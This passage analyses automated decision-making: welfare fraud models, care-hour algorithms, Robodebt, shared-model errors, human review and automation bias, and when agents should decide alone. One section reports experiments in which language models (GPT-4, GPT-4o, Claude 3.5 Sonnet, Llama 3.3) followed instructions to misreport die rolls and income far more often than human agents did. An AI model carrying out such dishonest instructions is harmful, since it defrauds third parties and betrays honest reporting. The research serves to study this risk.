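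Amsterdam gave MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* several versions of its model for flagging welfare applications to investigate, along with data on real applications. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025) reports their investigation. The developers didn't use nationality or gender as inputs, but when they tested the first version on past cases, it wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. They reduced the gap by changing how much weight different cases had in the training data. When the city tried the revised model on new applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often. It was also no better than the existing process at finding cases worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

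The reversal may have happened because the new applicants differed from the old ones, so a correction tuned to past cases no longer fitted. If so, testing a model on old records doesn't guarantee that it will stay fair. A live pilot is more informative, provided the deployer is willing to act on a bad result, as Amsterdam was.

Testing successfully showed that the Smart Check model failed. That failure doesn't show that the existing process was fair, because the caseworkers Amsterdam went back to relying on may have biases of their own.

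### Care hours in Arkansas: no field for the facts

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people on low incomes live at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to decide how many hours of care to approve. After that, the nurse entered answers to a fixed set of questions, and software used them to place the person in a category with a set number of hours. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Colin Lecher, The Verge, 2018) reports that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse who assessed her could not change the result.

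*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessor who, in answer to a question about foot problems, recorded that a person had none because that person was an amputee. The answer was literally correct, but it could make someone with a severe disability look healthier. A nurse free to decide would have seen at once that a missing foot was a reason for more help.

Dobbs and others learned how the system worked only because a legal aid lawyer, Kevin De Liban, went to court. The case also revealed that the software company had mistakenly used a version of the algorithm that ignored problems caused by diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, so hundreds of people were assigned the wrong number of hours, usually too few. In 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using the system because the state hadn't properly informed the public of the change. The state later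 replaced it with another assessment.

Arkansas had a reasonable argument for the change, since nurses judge differently and a coded rule gives the same result for the same answers. But the state could have kept the standard questions and let nurses override the result if they gave reasons. The programming mistakes and missing information were failures of automation, while the number of hours each category received and whether anyone could make an exception were policy choices.

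Officials can also lose their discretion because nobody updates the software. In 2022, Australia changed its law so that officials had to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling her benefit for failing to meet certain requirements, but the software went on cancelling benefits automatically. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that 964 jobseekers had lost their payments in this way. The country was still dealing with Robodebt, in which officials had pushed through an unlawful rule. This time parliament had made the rule more humane, and the agencies had failed to carry it out.

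Software can hurt people even when it doesn't make the decision. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* mentions the hundreds of British postmasters convicted of theft or fraud over twenty years because of flawed accounting software. Courts made those decisions, but they trusted the software's figures over the people who disputed them.

### When every deployer uses the same model

Someone refused by one bank can usually try another, but a person refused a benefit can't apply to a different government. This is partly why governments have a stronger duty than companies to give good reasons. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that this difference between governments and companies shrinks when many companies use the same model. An employer who rejects people for an arbitrary reason does limited harm if other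 employers' reasons differ. If they all use one model, its quirks can shut the same people out of a whole industry.

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would have repaid. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of good payers are refused by all three (0.1³). If the lenders share a model and a threshold, 10% are refused by all three, or 100 times as many. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor who examined the lenders one at a time would find no difference.

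Later studies have tested how often this happens. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that models trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same individuals. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (Toups et al., 2023) looked at commercial systems for recognising text, speech and images, and found that competing companies' systems all failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one company improved its system, it seldom fixed the cases that every other system got wrong.

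Buying models from different suppliers may protect against shared errors less than one would expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

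Some of this overlap must come from cases that are hard for any system, not from shared models or data. Most of these tests measured errors on standard datasets and didn't follow real applicants from one employer or bank to the next, so nobody knows how many people are refused everywhere. The problem is also older than AI. A mistake in a credit file can affect someone's applications to every lender that buys the file. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to decisions, so that different employers at least make different mistakes. A company that believes its model is accurate may be reluctant to do this, but it would give up little by randomizing decisions about applicants near the threshold.

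### Do people cheat more when a machine does it for them?

The people behind Robodebt had to write down the rule they wanted, but other kinds of software let someone ask for a result without specifying how to get it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports 13 experiments on whether this makes people more willing to cheat.

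In the basic task, participants rolled a die ten times in private and were paid according to the numbers reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6, so they could earn more by lying. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who used the machine instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
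|---|---|---:|
| Participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Machine following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest training data | About 50% |
| Machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of machine they were offered, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first experiment. The researchers' explanation is that people like to think of themselves as honest, and turning a dial towards profit feels less like lying than instructing a machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1. The dial's labels may also have led people to think that profit was an acceptable goal, but honesty stayed low when the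 researchers changed them.

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, both for another person and for a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more cheating from the machine than from the person. Many human agents refused to cheat, even though they were paid to follow instructions. By contrast, when told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time.

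In a further experiment, with a task closer to real life, participants earned money and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross as a tax. People instructing a machine intended to declare 82.9% of their income on average, against 85.0% for those instructing a person. The gap is small but could be expensive across a whole tax system. Over the two tasks, the people receiving instructions carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 60% to 95%. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating most, and vague reminders about fairness were less effective.

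The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may not apply to current ones. The finding about how people give orders is likely to hold for longer. But having a few cents at stake in an online experiment is very different from having a career at stake in a government department. The result is most relevant to deployers who give a system a broad goal, such as recovering as much money as possible, and don't ask how it does so. Köbis and colleagues cite a ride-hailing algorithm designed to maximise profit, which prompted drivers to move around to create artificial price surges. Robodebt shows that having to spell out a rule doesn't guarantee honesty either.

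### What people have gained

Automation has also made some services faster and easier to get. In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, Fuster and colleagues (2019) compared American lenders that handle applications largely online and automatically with traditional lenders. The automated lenders processed mortgages about 20% faster, after allowing for differences between borrowers and loans, and their borrowers did not default more often.

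Automation can also lead to more approvals. Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002), in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, found that software predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters did, which allowed lenders to approve more applicants, especially from groups that had often struggled to get a mortgage. They worked for Freddie Mac, a mortgage company that had developed such software, so they had an interest in the result. But the finding agrees with the long record of formulas outperforming experts.

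The largest gains may come from giving people things they are entitled to but never claim. In Michigan, eligible people with old convictions could ask a court to clear their records. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, found that only 6.5% of them had done so within five years. The procedure was slow and complicated, and many people didn't know about it. Among those whose records were cleared, wages rose by more than 22% within a year compared with their earlier wage trend, although people who apply may be unusually motivated.

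In 2023 Michigan began clearing many of these records automatically, without requiring people to apply. Software checks the type of offence and how much time has passed. State officials expected more than a million people to have at least one conviction cleared. Like Australia's Robodebt, the system applies a written rule to government records on a huge scale, but it can clear the convictions of people who do nothing, whereas Robodebt left such people with a debt.

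## Which decisions can be left to a machine?

Robodebt and Michigan's automatic clearing of convictions used much the same technology, but Robodebt was a disaster and the Michigan program has probably helped many people. A deployer therefore can't decide what to automate based on the technology alone. In his paper in *Foresight*, Ivanov looks for the answer in the characteristics of the decision.

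### Ivanov's criteria

Ivanov concludes that keeping people out of the loop is most suitable for quick, standardised and frequent decisions in a well-defined context, where a mistake by the AI would do little harm. Complex decisions that have very uncertain outcomes and raise significant ethical issues need a person in or on the loop. He thinks people should make decisions that require high transparency.

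The paper is conceptual, so these conclusions rest on argument rather than a comparison of real decisions. Ivanov analyses the relationship between people and artificial agents from the perspectives of agency theory, sustainability, legislation, economics and operations management. He doesn't link each characteristic to a perspective in his summary of the findings, but the standard reasoning of each field suggests the connections.

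Agency theory studies delegation, in which a principal has an agent act for it. The agent may have different interests from the principal and know more about what the agent is doing. A loan officer who earns a bonus for every loan, for example, may approve people who can't repay. Software has no such incentive, but the bank may give it the wrong target and may be unable to tell why it refused someone. Delegation is safest when the bank can say exactly what it wants and check the result, which favours standardised decisions in a well-defined context.

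Economics and operations management explain why volume and speed matter. A system costs a lot to build and test but very little per decision, so it may pay for itself on thousands of small loans but not on three company takeovers a year. The economic case also depends on how much mistakes cost, which is why one condition is that they do little harm. Operations management deals with how work moves through an organisation. If similar applications arrive faster than officers can read them, requiring a signature on each one creates a queue. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) argues similarly that a person can approve each action when there is plenty of time between decisions, as in planning a trajectory, but that supervising the system makes more sense when human decisions might come too late.

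Legislation limits what a machine may decide and determines who answers for its mistakes. If a court can ask why a bank refused someone a loan, the bank must be able to explain the refusal, which is one source of the demand for transparency. Considering sustainability means also looking at lasting effects on society and the environment. After ten years of automated lending, a bank may have nobody on its staff who can judge an unusual application, and its refusals may deepen poverty in districts that already lack credit. Such effects are uncertain and raise ethical issues, so they are a reason to keep a person involved.

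Some decisions meet all the criteria for automation. Michigan's are standardised and frequent, and someone whose conviction the software misses is no worse off than before. A decision on a benefit claim may also be quick, standardised and frequent, but a mistake can leave a family unable to pay the rent. Such a decision fails Ivanov's test for full automation because it can do serious harm, but it isn't complex, so it doesn't match his description of decisions that need a person either.

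People can also disagree about whether a context is well defined. Robodebt's designers acted as if annual earnings and benefit records contained everything that mattered, which was false for anyone with an uneven income.

Meyer describes four rules from 1985 for dividing work between people and machines. An organisation can follow the law, give the task to whichever does it better, compare costs and benefits, or consider the emotional and cognitive needs of the people involved. The last rule has no obvious counterpart in Ivanov's conclusions, but it matters. For example, people tolerate fewer accidents from driverless cars than from human drivers, so they may not accept a driverless car just because it is safer. Meyer offers no formula for combining the rules, so each organisation has to decide how much weight to give each one.

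### Automating part of a decision

A deployer can also automate some of the work and leave the rest to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes four stages that can be automated to different levels: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Its ten-level scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer acting without involving anyone. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless a person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

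Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the human role changes in kind between these two levels. Nothing happens without a person who is in the loop, whereas a person on the loop can redirect a system that runs by default. If the officer who handles benefit claims is ill for a week and nobody replaces her, the claims pile up at level 5, but at level 6 the software decides them all as the veto periods run out. A compulsory signature keeps the officer in the loop even if she barely glances at the file, so considering what happens in her absence shows what her role is but not how well she performs it.

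The four stages help explain what went wrong with Robodebt. Under the older system, software gathered only part of the information and officers did the rest. Robodebt automated most of the later stages too. The department could instead have used software to collect payslips and calculate each fortnight's entitlement, and left officers to decide whether to demand money. An agency can also let software grant claims but leave refusals to officials.

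One person can have several roles in the same system. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs human confirmation to change lanes, picks routes that a person can override, and brakes by itself in an emergency. A person couldn't intervene during the braking but may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count this as a form of human control, provided that people can review how the system behaved and revise the settings. *Humanwashing* (2026) warns that talk of "the loop" reduces such varied arrangements to a single dimension.

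Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, Kaber, that existing models of the stages and levels of automation may not describe how people behave when they operate complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match real-life observations. A deployer can still use the stages to specify who does what, but should test whether people and software work well together.

### When is it worth paying for review?

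A simple calculation can weigh the harm of mistakes against the cost of human review. In an invented example, a machine deciding alone errs in 3% of cases and costs €0.05 per case. If a person reviews every decision, the error rate falls to 1% and the cost rises to €4 per case. Review therefore adds €3.95 per case and prevents an error in 2% of cases, so it saves money on average when an error costs more than 3.95/0.02 = €197.50.

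Suppose a shop uses the machine to decide on €40 refunds, an agency uses it to decide on €5,000 benefits, and each error costs the full amount.

| Expected cost per case | Machine alone | With review |
|---|---:|---:|
| €40 refund | €1.25 | €4.40 |
| €5,000 benefit | €150.05 | €54.00 |

The shop should let the machine decide, and the agency should pay for review. Both results assume that reviewers catch two-thirds of the errors, and a deployer would have to check this assumption. If review only reduced the error rate from 3% to 2.9%, the break-even point would rise to €3,950.

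A deployer can also review only the doubtful cases. Suppose the machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 300 wrong, with 200 of the errors among the 1,000 cases with the least confident scores. Reviewers catch 150 of those 200 errors, but only 50 of the 100 among the other 9,000 cases. Reviewing all 10,000 cases would still leave an overall error rate of 1%, as before.

| Cases reviewed | Extra cost | Errors prevented | Cost per error prevented |
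|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 least confident | €3,950 | 150 | €26.33 |
| Other 9,000 | €35,550 | 50 | €711.00 |
| All 10,000 | €39,500 | 200 | €197.50 |

The shop should therefore have someone check the doubtful refunds after all, since preventing a €40 error there costs about €26. The agency should still review everything. A deployer whose errors cost €400 each would review everything if it looked only at the average, but it would do better to review only the doubtful cases. Reviewing only those cases works only if errors are concentrated where the machine's confidence is low.

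### Harms that the calculation can miss

If a machine decides a million refunds a year for a large retailer, it gets 30,000 wrong, and at €40 each these mistakes cost €1.2 million. The case for reviewing every refund is no stronger at this scale, because the cost of review grows as fast as the losses. The retailer would pay €3.95 million to prevent €800,000 of losses.

However, scale strengthens the case for improving the machine. If a €100,000 testing programme cut the error rate from 3% to 2%, it would save the retailer €400,000 a year but a shop with 10,000 refunds only €4,000. So when each decision can do little harm, a deployer has a good reason to leave people out of individual cases but still needs them to test the system. Small harms can also add up for one customer if the machine gets her case wrong every time.

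Errors can also happen all at once. An average error rate of 3% could mean a few mistakes every day, or a system that works perfectly for most of the year and gets everything wrong for 11 days. The expected number of errors is the same, but in the second case thousands of families could lose their benefits in the same week and overwhelm the office that handles appeals. Meyer mentions flash crashes, sudden collapses in market prices that automated trading can cause.

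A person on the loop may be more useful against such failures than a person in the loop. Checking 100 decisions each morning would cost the agency about €395, and a reviewer would quickly notice if every decision that day was wrong and could stop the system. Trading moves too fast even for this kind of check, so stock exchanges set limits in advance that halt trading automatically.

The calculation is most misleading when the deployer pays for review and someone else is harmed by the mistakes. An agency that wrongly refuses a €5,000 benefit keeps the money. Suppose one in 20 of the people it wrongly refuses appeals, and handling an appeal costs €500. On average a wrong refusal then costs the agency €25, far below the break-even point of €197.50, so review looks like a waste of money. The claimant's loss may be much more than €5,000 if she can't pay her rent and is evicted.

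### Responsible adoption

Grange and Pinsonneault argue in *The Responsible Adoption of (Highly) Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021) that research on why organisations adopt new technology concentrates on the benefits to the adopter. Automated decisions also have "second-hand effects" on people who never use the system. Their framework for responsible adoption covers both how an organisation considers automating and the decision it reaches.

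The process has four parts:

- **Functional scrutiny** means finding out how the system works, including what data it uses, what it predicts, what value it gives to each possible outcome, and which actions it takes.
- **Ethical reflexivity** means working out which moral values the system contains or promotes.
- **Stakeholder inclusiveness** means involving a representative set of the people concerned, such as those whose data the system uses and those subject to its decisions.
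- **Integrative evaluation** draws on the other three to assess the consequences as a whole and settle conflicts, for example between security and privacy, in light of the community's moral standards.

The resulting decision is responsible to the extent that it respects the community's values, considers long-term effects and can be inspected. Grange and Pinsonneault call the concern for long-term effects "foresightedness", which is close to the purpose of foresight studies. At the benefits agency, functional scrutiny would reveal that a wrong refusal counts as a €25 loss. Claimants taking part could then explain what a refusal would cost them, and the agency could redo the calculation with that figure.

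The framework is a theory about what would help, and Grange and Pinsonneault don't test it. They expect a more inclusive process to produce a better evaluation, but accept that a responsible process doesn't guarantee a responsible decision. They also don't say how bad the consequences must be before an organisation should give up on automating. The framework's standard for a decision is the community's values, so a system that treats an unpopular minority harshly could meet it, unless members of that minority have real influence over the evaluation.

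### Are people more transparent than machines?

The most debatable of Ivanov's three conclusions is that people should make the decisions that require high transparency. An agency that awards a benefit by a points rule can publish the rule, and any claimant can work out what she should get. Outsiders can test the rule on a thousand invented claimants and see who loses. They can't test an official this way, and she may not know exactly why she decided as she did, or may give a respectable reason that wasn't the real one.

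Grange and Pinsonneault describe three kinds of opacity identified by the researcher Jenna Burrell. An organisation may keep its software secret, the public may lack the skills to read it, or the system may be so complex that even experts find it hard to follow. A simple points rule is opaque only in the first two ways, and the agency can fix both by publishing the rule in plain language. A large model trained on data may be opaque in all three ways, so Ivanov's conclusion fits such models much better than coded rules.

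An agency that uses simple rules isn't necessarily open about them, though. Arkansas used coded rules to set care hours, and disabled people learned how the rules worked only by going to court. An official also has some advantages, since she can answer follow-up questions and explain how she took account of a circumstance that no rule mentions. *AI on the path to good decisions* argues for holding human and machine decision-makers to the same standard of accountability, partly because their contributions are now hard to tell apart. By that standard, an agency should compare the reasons its officials actually give with the reasons its software could provide, without assuming that either is more transparent.

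### Have AI agents moved the boundary?

AI agents can now handle long, open-ended tasks. For example, an agent could process a complicated disability claim from start to finish, reading the medical letters, requesting missing documents and issuing the decision. This has moved part of Ivanov's boundary. Standardised decisions in a well-defined context were good candidates for automation largely because machines handled them reliably, and a deployer can now test whether an agent is also reliable on messier work. But better agents don't reduce the harm of an eviction or settle a dispute over values. In such decisions, they mainly change how much it costs to keep a person involved.

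That cost may rise, because longer work takes longer to check. Suppose an agent errs in 3% of disability claims, and a caseworker can reduce this to 1% by spending two hours on each claim, at an extra cost of €75. Review then breaks even at a benefit of 75/0.02 = €3,750, so it is worthwhile for a €5,000 benefit. If a better agent errs in only 1.5% of claims and review still reduces this to 1%, the break-even point rises to €15,000 and review is no longer worthwhile for the same benefit. As agents become more capable, this calculation will more often favour leaving people out, even when a mistake would be very serious for the claimant.

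Some recent proposals therefore include limits that better performance can't remove. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, assigns each task a tier of autonomy according to how well structured it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that type of task. Some of its combinations follow, with higher tiers giving the AI more autonomy.

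| Type of task | Minor errors | Moderate errors | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well structured, easy to verify, mature AI performance | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Well structured, easy to verify, established AI performance | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Poorly structured or hard to verify | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| AI unproven on this type of task | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

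Even an AI with a mature record gets no further than tier 2 if errors could have serious legal, financial or safety consequences. It must also earn that record on the type of task in question, so an agent that writes excellent software would start as unproven on disability claims.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) is stricter. It recommends that a development team justify the use of an agent in writing before designing the system, and it rules agents out if nobody can verify the outcome, if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or if a fixed workflow already does the job adequately. A fixed workflow will often be adequate for the quick, standardised decisions that Ivanov would automate fully. Agents are therefore most useful for less structured work, which is closer to the kind where he wants a person involved.

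Low stakes and good performance may not be enough to justify delegation either. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) considers a decision fully delegable if the user's preferences are explicit, someone can verify the outcome and the stakes are low. Choosing what to watch has low stakes but fails the other two conditions, because people often work out what they want while choosing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise lists subjectivity, or how far success is a matter of preference, among the characteristics to consider before delegating a task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants distinguished how much work an AI should do from who should have authority over consequential decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for its own sake, which an agent can't do for them.

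Researchers are nevertheless trying agents on decisions that are both subjective and serious. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores an agent that acts as a patient's proxy in advance care planning, in which people set out what treatment they would want if they became unable to speak for themselves. By the time the agent is needed, the patient can no longer say whether it is right. However, human proxies often reinterpret or override a patient's wishes under stress or in a conflict. This weakens the case for always preferring a relative, but it doesn't show that an agent would represent the patient better.

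Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by making an action reversible. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether models take reversibility into account, for example by comparing how readily they move a file to the trash with how readily they delete it permanently. It also varies the stakes by replacing a disposable file with someone's thesis. Three computer science students labelled all 156 scenarios, and they agreed only moderately on whether the model should simply act (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample is small, but if three students disagree about computer files, people are unlikely to agree on a single boundary for benefits or medical care.

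An organisation can still set a boundary for its own agents. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every action, and proposes doing the same with agents. Under this proposal, an agent may act alone if its action is likely enough to meet all the organisation's conditions, and the required probability can rise with the severity of the action. Otherwise the agent must ask, hand the case to someone else or do nothing. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may still work when agents act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to monitor.

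The refund and benefit example shows how such a threshold could work. If a reviewer adds €3.95 to the cost of a case and errs 1% of the time, the machine should decide alone only when its own chance of error is below 1% + 3.95/*L*, where *L* is the loss in euros from a wrong decision. The threshold is about 10.9% for the €40 refund and 1.1% for the €5,000 benefit. These thresholds protect claimants only if the machine's estimated chance of error is accurate and the agency counts claimants' losses as well as its own.

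## Does a human reviewer make an automated decision legitimate?

When an automated decision seems risky, the usual remedy is to have a person check it. A reviewer costs less than new software, and the thought that someone has looked at the file is reassuring. The reviewer is supposed to catch the machine's errors, allow for unusual cases its designers didn't foresee, and take responsibility for the result. Researchers have mostly studied whether reviewers catch errors, and the results are discouraging.

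### Automation bias

A reviewer can correct a machine only if she is willing to disagree with it. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several experiments on this bias in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

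In one study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI's suggestion of how suspicious the image looked. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists were significantly less accurate, and even the experienced ones were affected. In another study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. They made worse choices when they saw a wrong recommendation with a brief, easily understood explanation. Organizations that deploy these systems often provide explanations to help reviewers, but an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

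Reviewers may also disagree with the machine for the wrong reasons. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on hiring and lending decisions in 2025 with 1,400 professionals. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

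Bad advice from a machine misleads people. Whether a reviewer does more good than harm also depends on how often she rejects good advice, so researchers need to compare decisions made by people alone, by machines alone and by the two together.

### People and machines together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. They expressed differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary, so that they could combine experiments on different tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

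The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. One of the pooled studies used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds gained a lot from the AI's help. People who were barely better than guessing at spotting fake reviews overruled the AI so often that the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's own. Across all the experiments, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

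Giving staff the final say tends to make decisions worse when the machine is better than they are, which is also when a deployer has the most reason to automate. This is a problem for anyone who relies on review as a safeguard, and it will affect more decisions as AI improves.

However, the experiments varied widely in their results and may not represent how organisations use AI in practice. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either people or AI alone, but were too few to rule out chance. The average loss is therefore evidence against the common arrangement in which a person decides after seeing the machine's output, and other ways of dividing the work may do better.

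Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The EDPS, however, cites research in which well-designed explanations reduced automation bias, so explanations may help in some settings and mislead in others.

### Judges with risk scores and language models

Judges are more experienced than most participants in such experiments, and their decisions have real consequences. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise or require cash bail. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, the risk tool that leads some courts to detain too many people. It scores people by age and criminal history, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

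The researchers analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw the tool's recommendation. The same judge decided cases with and without it, so differences between strict and lenient judges couldn't distort the comparison. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it, so the recommendation had some influence. But the judge made mistakes just as often either way, and didn't reliably override the tool in the right cases.

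Removing the judge would have made things worse, because following the tool alone would have meant demanding cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. When the judge didn't see the recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge demanded it in 25%. In the published version of the study, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that replacing the judge with a large language model also led to more mistakes. These are interim results from one county, which the researchers present mainly to illustrate their method.

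In the New York bail study, a model outperformed the judges, but the study used a different kind of model from the Wisconsin trial and compared decisions at equal rates of detention. The Wisconsin trial tested a simpler formula, whose recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. The two studies suggest that a court can't assume that its tool is better than its judges or that its judges will improve on the tool.

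Other courts seem to have had similar experiences. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pre-trial and sentencing decisions. Judges may be less inclined than other staff to defer to software, perhaps because overruling people is part of their job. But there is little research on how responses vary between judges or courts.

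Training can change how people use a language model. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes a 2026 experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. One group got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on GPT-4 that searches Pakistani laws and rulings, and six 90-minute lectures on which tasks it suited and how to check its answers. A second group got the assistant and a general seminar on technology and law, and a third got only the seminar.

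Access to the assistant alone achieved little. The judges who attended the lectures used it four times as much as those who got it with only the general seminar, and they used it more for editing and summarising. They were also more likely to decide a case themselves and use the assistant only to write up their reasoning. In districts with a moderate share of trained judges, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and the appeal rate fell slightly. The judges were asking for help rather than reviewing a machine's verdicts, so the trial is only indirect evidence about review. It does suggest that formal power to decide is not enough to ensure that a person keeps making the decision.

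### How a reviewer can add errors

The earlier calculation of when review is worth its cost was based on the assumption that review reduces errors. But a reviewer will also overturn some correct decisions. In an invented example, a machine decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 3% wrong. The reviewer catches half of the errors but overturns 2% of the correct decisions.

| Machine's decisions | Number | Wrong after review |
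|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong | 300 | 150 |
| Correct | 9,700 | 194 |
| Total | 10,000 | 344 |

Errors rise from 3% to 3.44%, and the agency has also paid for the review. The reviewer leaves 98% of the correct decisions alone, so she isn't careless. But correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by more than 32 to 1, so her low rate of mistaken changes adds more errors than her high rate of successful corrections removes. Fraud flags are often wrong for the same reason.

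If the machine's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *w* of its correct decisions, the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. Review therefore reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. With the other figures unchanged, review would reduce errors if the reviewer caught more than 64.7% of the machine's errors, if she overturned less than 1.55% of its correct decisions, or if the machine were wrong more than 3.85% of the time.

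| Change to the example | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3% | 3.44% |
| Reviewer catches 70% of errors | 3% | 2.84% |
| Reviewer wrongly overturns only 1% | 3% | 2.47% |
| Machine errs in 6% of cases | 6% | 4.88% |
| Machine errs in 1% of cases | 1% | 2.48% |
| Reviewer sees only 1,000 doubtful cases, which contain 200 of the 300 errors | 3% | 2.16% |

Sending the reviewer only the doubtful cases gives the lowest error rate in the table without requiring her to become more accurate. She catches 100 of the 200 errors and wrongly changes only 16 of the 800 correct decisions. The table also shows that a reviewer who improves a poor machine's decisions can make a good machine's worse, so an agency that upgrades its software should test the review again.

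Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the reviewer's 150 corrections all restored benefits to families who needed them, and her 194 mistakes were all small overpayments, the agency might reasonably keep her. It would be accepting more errors to prevent the worst ones, which is defensible if the agency states this policy openly.

### The unusual case

Meehl's broken leg, a relevant fact that the formula doesn't include, is probably the best argument for having a person review a decision, but someone has to notice it. The EDPS warns deployers not to assume that software will hand over cases it can't handle. Even when a system detects that its output is very uncertain, it may carry on unless its designers have built in a way to refer the case to someone. A benefits system could, for example, alert an official when a claimant's income records conflict with what she has declared.

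The reviewer also needs to be free to act on what she notices. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change a person's category, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. For many jobseekers, the effect was probably much the same as in Arkansas, where the nurse who assessed Tammy Dobbs had no power to change the result.

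In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Designers also tend to leave people with whatever they couldn't automate, which may be the hardest part of the job. Her argument applies most strongly to fast technical processes that nobody can follow in real time. A caseworker who can telephone a claimant is better placed to check a decision, because she can get information the machine doesn't have.

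### Liable but not in control

A reviewer is also supposed to ensure that someone is responsible for the decision. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, argues that the reviewer often takes the blame for a decision she had little chance to influence. He calls a system "quasi-automated" if it includes people only to rubber-stamp its output.

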